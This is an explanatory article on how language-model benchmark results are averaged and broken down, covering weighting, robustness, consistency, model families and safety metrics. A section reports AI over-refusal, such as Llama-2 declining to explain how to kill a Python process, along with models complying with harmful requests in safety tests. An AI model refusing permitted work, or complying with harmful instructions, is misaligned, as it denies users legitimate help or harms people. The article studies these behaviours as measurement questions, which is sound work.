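# Aggregate and disaggregated reporting of language model benchmark results

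## What is being averaged when benchmark results are reported?

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the responses. Developers and outside evaluators run benchmarks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to compare how capable and safe they are. Most readers see only an aggregate result, which is one number that summarises many results, such as the mean score of all the models in a group. A disaggregated result gives separate results for the parts of the group, which may be models, hazard categories, languages or single test questions.

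The broadest aggregates compare two whole classes of model, such as open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, or "weights" (the numbers it learns in training), and run the model. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or licensed hosts. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each 270 harmful instructions. The median closed model violated medical ethics on 23.7% of the instructions, compared with 72.8% for the median open-weight model. These two percentages summarize 19,440 responses, and they depend a good deal on how the evaluators calculated them from those responses.

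### From a response to a model's score

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. One of Nakao and Takemoto's items instructs a robot to ignore an emergency alarm panel that is sounding. The model under test either refuses or returns a plan of action. A second language model, GPT-5.4, then read the exchange, scored the harm from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and listed every principle of the American Medical Association's ethics code that the response broke. A response that broke at least one principle counted as a violation. This count ignores severity, because a half-hearted engagement with the request and a complete execution of it can both count as one violation. Ignoring severity made little difference here, since the models ranked in almost exactly the same order when Nakao and Takemoto counted harm scores of 3 and above instead.

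Multiple-choice questions need no judge because a program can compare the chosen letter with the right one, but with free text the choice of judge can matter a lot. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and had two judge models label the same responses. The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on how often it complied with harmful ones (0.356). One judge put the harmful compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11%, the other at 1.12%. Some evaluators use several judges to reduce this problem. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used the majority label of three judges, or the most restrictive label when all three disagreed.

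The choice of grading metric can change which class of model scores higher. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) applies new grading metrics to a cybersecurity benchmark. On one stage of the benchmark, the median open-weight model scored 0.63 and the median closed model scored 0.43 under the benchmark's own metric. Under the new metric, they scored 0.63 and 0.70 respectively.

Evaluators next average over items. The simplest method gives each item the same weight, but evaluators often average within subjects first and then across them, so an item in a small subject counts for more than an item in a large one. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) used the second method for one of its three test sets and the first for the other two. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a collection of five safety benchmarks, gave each benchmark a fifth of the final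 score. The smallest holds 100 prompts and the largest 58,492 questions, so, based on the listed sizes, one prompt in the smallest has about 585 times the weight of one question in the largest. This choice may well be right, since weighting every item equally would make a single test of social bias account for about 59% of the score because it is the longest.

The item average also hides the pattern of success and failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that mean success cannot distinguish an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. A user can work around predictable failures. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ranked models by subject on its English tests and found that the typical model placed five ranks higher in its best subject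 than in its worst. Models with similar overall accuracy had quite different strengths.

### Accuracy, robustness and consistency

Accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ items

Robustness is how little that score changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a rewording of the prompt. Nalbandyan and colleagues ran nine open-weight models with ten wordings of each prompt and reported the mean, the lowest and the highest accuracy, so that

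spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

and a small spread means a robust model. The lowest figure is useful by itself as a worst case. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama-3 70B had nearly the same best accuracy across all the variations the researchers tried (71.1% and 72.4%), but the first fell as low as 60.6% and the second only to 68.8%. Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio instead: accuracy on reworded prompts divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1.

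Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same or an equivalent question, whether or not the answer is right. For each item, Nalbandyan and colleagues compare every pair of answers the model gave:

consistency = matching pairs of answers ÷ all pairs of answers, averaged over items

The three scores can differ widely. Suppose three models answer five multiple-choice items, each in two wordings. For each item, Model A picks the same wrong option in both wordings.

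| Model | Correct, first wording | Correct, second wording | Mean accuracy | Spread | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | 0% | 0 points | 100% |
| B | items 1, 2, 3 | items 3, 4, 5 | 60% | 0 points | 20% |
| C | items 1 to 5 | items 1, 2 | 70% | 60 points | 40% |

Model A is perfectly consistent but gets every item wrong. Model B changed its answer on four of the five items, yet it looks perfectly robust because it scores 60% under either wording. Model C has the highest accuracy of the three and by far the widest spread.

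Accuracy and consistency also diverge in real models, though less neatly. When Nalbandyan and colleagues held the prompt fixed and varied only the random seed, the smallest model in their set, Qwen-2 7B, was the most consistent on two of the three test sets (95.8% and 92.5%) despite low accuracy on both. By contrast, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on one of them varied by only 2.3 points across seeds, but just 54.4% of its answer pairs matched. Accuracy and consistency did rise together across the whole set of models, so the two scores are related, but neither can replace the other.

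Studies also define "consistency" differently. Rabanser and colleagues run the same task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that gave a different wrong answer on every run would score 1 on this measure and 0 on the pairwise one.

### Why a safety score needs two rates

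Safety benchmarks mostly count what a model does with requests it should turn down. The violation rate is the share of harmful requests to which a judge finds the response unsafe:

violation rate = unsafe responses to harmful requests ÷ harmful requests

A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% and be of no use to anybody. Hence a second measure:

over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless requests ÷ harmless requests

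Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often comes from surface features of the wording. Al Hasan and Biswas quote Llama-2 declining to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, because it could not help to harm "any living being". To measure over-refusal, Nakao and Takemoto had each of their 270 harmful instructions rewritten as a harmless one of similar length and structure, then counted explicit refusals of the harmless versions.

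A model's rates of over-refusal and unsafe compliance can both be low or both be high. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline requests, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 0.16% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but complied unsafely with 29.71% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 11.70% of harmful ones.

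Studies disagree on whether a model's over-refusal rate predicts its violation rate. Al Hasan and Biswas report practically no correlation across their models (−0.032) and conclude that the two failures are independent. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. Its Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but gave substantive responses to only 78–84% of benign prompts. One model, Airavata, may explain part of the disagreement. Recalculating from Al Hasan and Biswas's published OR-Bench scores without it gives a correlation of about −0.38, which, like the SSP-Bench result, links more over-refusal to fewer violations. With some twenty models, that is weak evidence. Measuring both rates is useful in either case. If they are unrelated, measuring one gives no information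 about the other, and if they trade off, a low violation rate could come from a model refusing too much.

A single refusal rate for harmful and harmless requests together is worse than a separate rate for either kind. Weidener and colleagues, who work for a company that builds AI for science, gave 19 models 141 biology prompts at three levels of risk. Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing the risky prompts while answering the harmless ones, but it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

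Combining the two rates into one safety score again requires a choice of weights. Only one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety tests for false refusals, and it also contains unsafe prompts, so false refusals can change the total by less than a fifth. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability average. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average score.

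### From models to families

A model family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is the set of models that one developer releases under a common name, across versions and sizes. An average over a family usually weights every model equally, however large, old or widely used it is. The average therefore does not show the difference between this year's flagship (the largest model of a release) and a compact model, which is cheaper and small enough to fit on a laptop.

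The boundaries of a model family are partly a matter of convention. Anyone with the weights of an open model can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and publish the result, and the derivatives soon outnumber the originals. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement counts more than 100,000 variants of the company's open models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) uses an explicit rule that puts two models in the same family if the same organisation published them and their names share a series label. That rule puts one group's fine-tunes of a Llama model outside Meta's family. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) instead takes its families from the names on a public leaderboard, and one of them is "google", which is an organisation.

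Models could also be grouped by ancestry. Nakao and Takemoto's set includes 14 medical models, each fine-tuned from a general one. Some models in the medical series Aloe are built on Llama 3.1 and others on Qwen 2.5, so grouping by ancestry would split Aloe between two families, even though its models share a name.

These boundaries matter as soon as somebody averages again. The five leaderboard families in *Efficient Benchmarking* contain 58 or 59 models for Qwen and 19 or 20 for each of the others. If every model counts once, Qwen makes up about 43% of the pooled result; if every family counts once, 20%. (Uneven groups can do stranger things to a comparison than tilt it, including reversing its direction.)

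### Open-weight and closed

Developer type, at the top of the chain, groups models by kind of developer or release, most often open-weight against closed. Some sources write "proprietary" for closed. "Open-weight" and "closed" each cover a range of arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, and people commonly call the first four "closed": models that no outsider can use, models that outsiders can use only through an application, models they can also call from their own software, and models they can fine-tune through the developer's service. Evaluators outside the company can't test the first kind, so "closed" in a benchmark table covers only the closed models that developers chose to offer to outsiders.

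The remaining three levels run from weights alone to weights, data and code without restrictions on use. Only the last is fully open source, which requires releasing the training data and code as well as the weights, under terms that let people use, study, modify and share them freely. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but not the training code, and attaches conditions to the licence, so Bengio and colleagues call them open-weight rather than open source. Press coverage and company announcements often fail to distinguish the two. A permissive licence, such as Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence, determines what people may do with the weights but does not by itself give them the training data.

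Nakao and Takemoto's two developer-type groups, open and closed, separate models by how they are released, not by who developed them. The form of release also leads to some differences in how evaluators can run the tests. Google releases Gemma as open weights in several sizes, sells access to its closed Gemini models, and says it built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3. Nakao and Takemoto tested both lines, so Google's models contribute to both groups' medians. OpenAI, which mainly develops closed models, released two open-weight models in August 2025.

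*OSReward* (2026) compares how well models judge whether a computer-operating agent has completed its task. Closed models scored higher on average than open-weight models, mainly because the open-weight group included small models with low scores. The best open-weight judges scored close behind the best closed ones. The average therefore describes how the tested open-weight models did as a group, but it is little help in choosing between the leading models. Before interpreting a gap between two such groups, readers need to know what an average over models describes and how the comparison changes when that average is broken down.

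## How can an average over models mislead?

Suppose a benchmark tests three models from each of two families, and the models score 74, 75 and 76 in the first family and 50, 80 and 95 in the second. Both families average 75. That average is a good guide to any model in the first family, since each scores within one point of it. In the second family, the closest model is 5 points from the average and the weakest is 25 points below it.

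### Variation between and within families

Statisticians measure how much an average leaves out by splitting the total variation in scores into two parts:

total variation = between-family variation + within-family variation

Σ(score − overall mean)² = Σ(family mean − overall mean)² + Σ(score − own family's mean)²

Each sum runs over all models. The share of variance between families, written η² ("eta squared"), is the first part divided by the total:

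η² = between-family variation ÷ total variation

In the example, both family means equal the overall mean, so η² is 0 and all the variation lies within families. Nearly all of it comes from the second family (1,050 of 1,052 squared points), which η² does not reflect. Two other invented families score 70, 75, 80 and 80, 85, 90. Their overall mean is 80, the between-family part is 6 × 25 = 150, the within-family part is 50 + 50 = 100, and η² is 150 ÷ 250 = 0.6. In this case, knowing a model's family helps predict its score, but 40% of the variation remains unexplained.

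Other measures of spread can be split in the same way. *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents redo analyses from published science. One of its cases splits the inequality in US National Institutes of Health research grants into parts within and between groups of researchers. From 1985 to 2020, the part within groups was always larger, whether researchers were grouped by career stage, gender, race or degree. Liu and colleagues add that this is an accounting exercise and does not identify a cause. Likewise, an η² of 0.6 doesn't mean that family membership causes 60% of the differences among models.

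η² also overstates family differences when each family has few models. A family's mean moves up or down with the luck of its particular members, and η² counts that movement as a difference between families. With one model per family there is no within-family variation at all, so η² equals 1 as long as the scores differ. If family made no difference and N models fell into g families at random, the expected value of η² would be

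(g − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

For ten families of two models, that is 9 ÷ 19, or 0.47. For ten families of ten, it is 9 ÷ 99, or 0.09. A common correction subtracts this head start:

corrected η² = 1 − (1 − η²) × (N − 1) ÷ (N − g)

An η² of 0.6 shrinks to 0.24 with ten families of two, but only to 0.56 with ten families of ten.

### Ahead in every tier, behind overall

An average also depends on which models it includes. In the next invented example, an evaluator tests ten closed and ten open-weight models. Most of the closed models are flagships, and most of the open-weight ones are compact.

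| | Flagships | Compact models | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 88 (8 models) | 60 (2 models) | 82.4 |
| Open-weight | 90 (2 models) | 62 (8 models) | 67.6 |
| Open-weight minus closed | +2 | +2 | −14.8 |

The open-weight models lead by 2 points in each tier but trail by 14.8 points overall because a smaller share of them are flagships. Flagships score 28 points more than compact models in either group, and they make up 80% of the closed group but only 20% of the open-weight group. This difference in mix gives the closed group an advantage of 0.6 × 28 = 16.8 points, which the open-weight models' 2-point lead within each tier reduces to 14.8. If each group had five flagships and five compact models, the averages would be 74 for closed and 76 for open-weight.

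This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison or correlation changes direction when groups are pooled. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, describe it as a conflict between comparing two candidates on their aggregate performance and comparing them case by case. In a university admissions example from a test question in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), Department A admits a smaller share of its applicants than Department B, but a larger share of the science applicants and a larger share of the humanities applicants. This can happen because the two departments attract different applicants.

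Correlations can reverse in the same way. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses a constructed dataset in which students who study longer get better grades overall (a correlation of +0.63) but worse grades within every subgroup (about −0.96). In real evaluations, pooling sometimes hides an effect without reversing it, as in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which tests whether training against one kind of bias worsens others.

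We cannot determine from the arithmetic whether to use the pooled or the split comparison. In the example, someone who needs a model that runs on a laptop should look at the compact column, and someone with no such limit should look at the flagships. The overall average would mislead both, but it is the right figure for someone who wants to know how a model picked at random from each group will perform, provided the models on the evaluator's list resemble those available.

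The pooled figure can also be right for a causal question. If developers release open-weight models in small sizes *because* they want people to run them at home, then small size is part of what open release brings about, and comparing only models of equal size removes part of the effect. If the evaluator simply happened to pick small open-weight models, size is a nuisance and the comparison within tiers is better. (The hospital-robot study by Nakao and Takemoto raises this question too.)

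### How much each model counts

Even a fixed list of models can be weighted in several ways. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that family X has ten models that average 60, family Y has two that average 90, and Y's models handle 90% of all requests.

| Weighting | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Each model equally | (10 × 60 + 2 × 90) ÷ 12 | 65 |
| Each family equally | (60 + 90) ÷ 2 | 75 |
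| By use | 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 90 | 87 |

An average that counts each model equally describes the catalogue of models, and a developer can shift it by releasing more variants of the same model. Giving each family equal weight prevents this, but a family's only model then has as much influence as all the models in a family of ten. Weighting by use comes closest to what people encounter, but it requires traffic data, and the average will change as users switch models even if no model changes.

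When models answer different numbers of items, pooling their responses gives more weight to the models that answered more, which can also go unnoticed. If one model gives 10 unsafe responses to 100 requests and another gives 90 to 300, the mean of their violation rates is 20%, while the pooled rate is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. Yuan and colleagues point out that the two figures always agree when the models have equal denominators or equal rates.

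*SCIRIGOR* weights results by model family in an analysis comparing "raw" language models with "shaped-up" ones, which have had further training to follow instructions or suit human preferences. The analysis covers 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration. It calculates the difference between shaped-up and raw models within each family, then averages the three differences with equal weight so that the largest family does not dominate.

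The data come from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The newest models they tested date from 2023, so the results are historical. They gave each model five sets of tasks, including addition, anagrams and science questions, in 15 wordings. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (the model declined or wrote something that wasn't an answer). Shaped-up models were correct more often and less sensitive to wording, but they also gave more wrong answers because they seldom avoided a question.

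Weighting the families equally makes little difference here, because they are nearly the same size. BLOOM, the largest, has 12 of the 32 models, and equal weighting lowers its weight only from 37.5% to 33.3%. The uneven split between raw and shaped-up models is the bigger problem.

| Family | Raw models | Shaped-up models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4 | 6 |
| LLaMA | 7 | 3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 6 |

In a pooled comparison, LLaMA would make up 41% of the raw group and 20% of the shaped-up group, so part of the result would be a difference between LLaMA and the other two families. Taking differences within families removes this problem, but the GPT family's raw models all date from 2020 and are mostly small, while its shaped-up models include GPT-4. The GPT difference, which makes up a third of the equally weighted average, therefore mixes the effect of further training with those of size and age. Nine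 BLOOM and LLaMA models exist in both a raw and a shaped-up version, and Zhou and colleagues used these pairs to separate further training from scale. The shaped-up versions still avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports their summary scores also publish a detailed breakdown. For example, their own breakdown by difficulty shows that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones, where users least expect mistakes. In a later online document, they collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the failures still occurred, but not how often.

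### Forty models can count as nine

Models in a family often share training data, methods or even starting weights, so a good score for one makes good scores for its relatives more likely. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) found that they could reconstruct family trees of models from the models' outputs. They also used similarities between outputs to predict benchmark scores, and tested each prediction on a family they had left out entirely, because scores within a family can be highly correlated. An average over forty related models therefore rests on less evidence than an average over forty unrelated ones.

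How much less follows from a short calculation. Suppose that every score has variance σ², that scores in the same family have correlation ρ, and that scores in different families are uncorrelated. The sum of the m scores in one family then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the first term comes from the models and the second from the links between them. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the family's mean:

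σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ m

An average over n models in equal families is an average over n ÷ m independent family means, so its variance is

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ n

An average over k independent models would have variance σ² ÷ k. The effective number of models is the k that makes the two equal:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Forty models in five families of eight, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.5, are equivalent to 40 ÷ 4.5, or about 9, independent models. The standard error of their average is then 2.1 times what it would be for 40 independent models. Adding more models to the same families hardly helps, because at ρ = 0.5 a family never counts for more than two independent models, so five families never count for more than ten. Forty models from twenty families of two would count for about 27.

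The correlation ρ is the share of variance between families in the wider population of models, so the corrected η² gives a rough estimate of it. If families hardly differ, dependence barely lowers the effective number of models. That number matters only when somebody wants to generalise beyond the 40 models tested, for example from the open-weight models in a benchmark to open-weight models as a class.

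Small sets of models give unreliable results even before this discount. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared 15 models and put the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. It cites advice to use at least ten models when checking whether two benchmarks agree, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models they include.

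Most published estimates of the effective number are for panels of models that vote on an answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how short pieces of text relate to each other and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391 on the main dataset. Treating the whole panel as a single family gives an effective number of 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2.

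Model family explained little of this. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different providers. On one leaderboard dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families also made identical errors on the hardest questions.

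These findings weaken the assumption that separate families are independent, so nine may be too high a count for the forty models. They don't give a better count, because Kohli's correlation is between errors on single questions, while ρ in the formula is between overall scores. Two models' errors can overlap even when one model is far more accurate.

The method of estimation also matters. Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, asked five models which of some 65,000 Linux packages involve cryptography. The number of "yes" votes per package varied 3.1 times as much as it would for independent voters, so they counted the five models as 5 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.6, independent voters. But that calculation assumes every package has the same chance of a "yes". Five good judges working independently would also agree often,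 because some packages involve cryptography and others don't, so 1.6 is probably too low. Kohli avoids this problem by correlating errors instead of answers.

### Mean, median, best and worst

The mean is only one way to summarise a group. For the two families at the start, the alternatives look like this:

| Summary | 74, 75, 76 | 50, 80, 95 | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75 | 75 | a model picked at random, on average |
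| Median | 75 | 80 | the model in the middle |
| Best | 76 | 95 | what a careful chooser can get |
| Worst | 74 | 50 | what a careless chooser risks |

People often prefer the median because a few extreme scores have little effect on it. However, it doesn't correct for a lopsided mix of models, and it can make the distortion worse. In the flagship example, the median closed model is a flagship scoring 88, and the median open-weight model is a compact one scoring 62. The closed group therefore leads by 26 points on the median, compared with 14.8 on the mean. Yet the open-weight group is ahead when comparing either the best model in each group (90 to 88) or the worst (62 to 60).

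A popular way to remove near-duplicates is to keep only the best model from each family. When *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) did this, reducing 148 models to 96, its estimate of how many separate abilities the benchmarks measure fell by only about 10%, from 4.80 to 4.33.

The best score is also biased upward, an effect that *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyses as the winner's curse. Even if each model's measured score is right on average, the top-scoring model is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Suppose all the models in a family have a true score of 75, with normally distributed measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of two models will then score 76.1 on average and the best of ten will score 78.1, so the larger family looks better even though every model is equally good.

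The choice of summary also matters for repeated runs of a single model. *Beyond accuracy* ran 12 models three times each on an automated medical assessment task. Several were almost perfectly accurate whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run, which an average over completed runs would not show.

### Composite scores

A composite score averages different measures of the same model, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The three imaginary models that illustrated accuracy, spread and consistency earlier show how far this can go. If robustness is 100 minus the spread, a simple composite ranks them in the opposite order to their accuracy:

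| Model | Accuracy | Robustness | Consistency | Mean of the three | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60.0 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50.0 | 40 |

Model A wins although it gets every question wrong. A composite that takes the lowest of the three scores gives the opposite ranking, because a high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on another.

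Liu and colleagues follow this weakest-link principle in *SCIRIGOR*, where an agent's scientific claim scores no higher than the weakest step in its best line of support, which runs from the data through the computation and the chart. The six component scores they publish average 74.9 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and 69.7 for GPT-5.6 at a low setting. But GPT-5.5 completed 18% of cases with every required claim fully supported, while GPT-5.6 completed none. GPT-5.6's average was raised considerably by a score of 97.9% for claims that matched its own results, although only 47.2% of those results were faithful to the original study.

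The choice of weights can also change which model ranks first. Hirsch and colleagues combined recall (the share of cryptographic packages a model finds) with specificity (the share of other packages it correctly leaves out), at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They used this score to choose a panel of three models, but the same formula can rank single models. On their first round of results, Phi ranks first with those weights, Llama with equal weights, and Mistral with the weights swapped. Hirsch and colleagues had good reason to favour recall because they wanted a first filter that would miss as little as possible, but someone with a different purpose could use the same data to justify a different choice.

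Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence, because some benchmarks measure overlapping things. *BenchScope* (2026) examined the six benchmarks in Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of 4,576 models, and estimated that they carried only about 1.7 independent signals. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, put models in nearly the same order in every subgroup tested. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, added the most new information. A plain average gives IFEval a sixth of the weight and repeatedly counts much of what the other five have in common.

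### What an average does well

Averaging cancels out errors that differ from one measurement to the next. A single model's score on 100 items can have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, while the average over nine such models has a standard error of at most 1.7 points if their errors are independent. The gain is smaller if items depend on each other. Setting the averaging rule in advance also leaves less room for selective reporting than a table with forty rows, where almost anyone can find a row that favours the model they prefer.

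Averages work best when the parts mostly agree. When they don't, pooling users' preferences can make two models look evenly matched even though each is clearly better at some tasks or in some languages. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that splitting these preferences by language and task gave much more decisive results between pairs of models than splitting them at random.

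*GENSTRAT* (2026) found much more agreement when it ranked 12 models on 50 strategy games. Rankings from a random 25 of the games had a median correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking. With only five games the median was still 0.89, although one in twenty of these smaller subsets gave 0.68 or below. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the full ranking includes the games in each subset. The full ranking also matched the head-to-head results for 41 of the 47 pairs of models that played each other, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant.

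## How much do models of the same family differ in accuracy, robustness and consistency?

Models from the same developer can score almost the same on one measure and very differently on another, even within a single study. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) asked 15 models from six families to make moral judgements while playing a character. A model's family predicted almost exactly how much its answers varied when the researchers repeated a question, but predicted much less accurately how much they varied from one character to another.

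### Repeating a moral judgement

The characters, or personas, were 100 short descriptions of people. The questions came from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test with 30 items about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 5. Every model answered every question ten times as every persona, which makes 30,000 answers per model. Costa and colleagues then calculated two scores:

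moral robustness = 1 ÷ (standard deviation of the ten repeated ratings, averaged over all personas and questions)

moral susceptibility = standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings, averaged over all questions

The name "robustness" is confusing, because the input stays the same across the ten attempts, so by the usual definitions this score measures consistency. Susceptibility measures how much a model's answers change when its role changes. Some change is desirable, since a model playing a strict traditionalist shouldn't give the same answers as one playing a rebel.

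| Family | Models | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 92, 108 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash Lite | 10, 28 | 1.04, 0.81 |
| GPT | 4o, 4o Mini, 4.1, 4.1 Mini, 4.1 Nano | 10, 13, 14, 11, 12 | 0.79, 0.66, 0.82, 0.83, 0.72 |
| Llama | 4 Maverick, 4 Scout | 4.4, 4.6 | 0.71, 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.1 | 3.3, 4.1 | 0.70, 0.79 |
| Grok | 4, 4 Fast | 3.3, 3.3 | 0.77, 0.92 |

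A robustness of 108 means that repeated ratings had an average standard deviation of about 0.009 points, while 3.3 means a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

Costa and colleagues report that differences between families account for 96.3% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness (η² = 0.963). When they shuffled the models among the families at random, fewer than 1 in 50,000 shuffles gave an η² this high. Five of the six families have only two models, which inflates η², and random families of these sizes would average 0.36. Correcting for this lowers η² only to 0.94. Without the two Claude models, η² is still 0.89, or 0.84 after correction. About four fifths of the variation within families comes from the Gemini pair, in which the smaller model is almost three times as robust as the larger one.

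For robustness, these 15 models therefore carry about as much information as five independent ones.

However, in most of the pairs both models belong to the same generation, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, so the study mainly tests whether models of one generation resemble each other. Only the GPT and DeepSeek families include more than one version. Those versions score alike, but they are close successors.

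Costa and colleagues attribute the family differences to post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. This is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training. How developers host their models might also contribute. Rabanser and colleagues note that a model can respond differently to identical requests even when its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, is zero. The causes include rounding errors and server load, and models from the same developer may run on similar systems.

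The size of the gaps also depends on temperature. Costa and colleagues measured the 33-fold difference between the most and least robust models at a low temperature of 0.1. In separate tests on the five GPT models, robustness fell steeply as the temperature rose and the gaps between models narrowed, although the models stayed in the same order.

For susceptibility, η² was 0.539, or 0.28 after correction. Random shuffles produced a result at least as strong about one time in seven (p = 0.137). Costa and colleagues conclude that susceptibility does not depend on family, but 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate family effect. There is also less variation to explain, because the most susceptible model scored only 1.6 times as high as the least. Larger models seemed slightly more susceptible than smaller ones in the same family, though this could also be chance (p = 0.150).

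Even the two Claude models, whose totals are similar, may differ on particular topics. Sonnet 4.5 was about twice as robust as Haiku 4.5 on questions about harm (175 to 84), while Haiku was more than three times as robust on questions about fairness (269 to 80). Both gaps are less than twice their standard errors, so they are at most weak evidence of a real difference.

### Family resemblance in open-ended answers

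Moral ratings are single digits. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, looked at longer texts instead. Sixteen models wrote 30 assessments each of 15 invented psychotherapy cases. The therapist who wrote the cases designed seven of them to allow genuinely different readings. The researchers converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored each model by how far it stood from the rest:

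dissent = 1 − average similarity to the other models' texts on the same case

Models from the same line, such as the two Gemmas, tended to group together, but only five lines had more than one model, and those had just two each. Four of the five pairs had a larger and a smaller model. Size made a clear difference within these pairs, but the larger model was the more unusual one in some and the smaller model in others.

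Across all the texts, the identity of the model accounted for 47.2% of the variance in dissent, and the case accounted for 19.9%. Lines group these same models, so the line a model belongs to can account for at most 47.2% of the variance.

This share depends heavily on how Vega-Barbas and colleagues cleaned the data. They removed 78 of 7,160 texts because the output was broken, for example by endless repetition or a switch to the wrong language. Model identity accounted for only about 12% of the variance in the full set, according to their published figures. Removing the broken texts slightly reduced the effect of model identity but cut the random variation around it by more than 90%, so model identity's share rose. The removal was reasonable, but about 1% of the outputs determined whether model identity looked like a minor influence or the main one.

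The models also differed within a narrow range. All 16 together produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct assessments per case, compared with 1.43 when the researchers reran a single model. A model's dissent score measures its distance from the rest of the panel, so it depends on which other models are included, and the most unusual model in one panel was not always the most unusual in another.

### Changes from one release to the next

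Comparing successive releases is a harder test of whether models in the same family behave alike. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models from three families and one closed model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They took 16 prompts from each of six datasets and rephrased them without changing their meaning, making some versions politer or ruder, adding stray spaces or punctuation to others, and shortening or lengthening others.

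For each prompt, they compared the response to every rephrased version with the response to the original and combined the changes:

instability = √(average of the squared changes)

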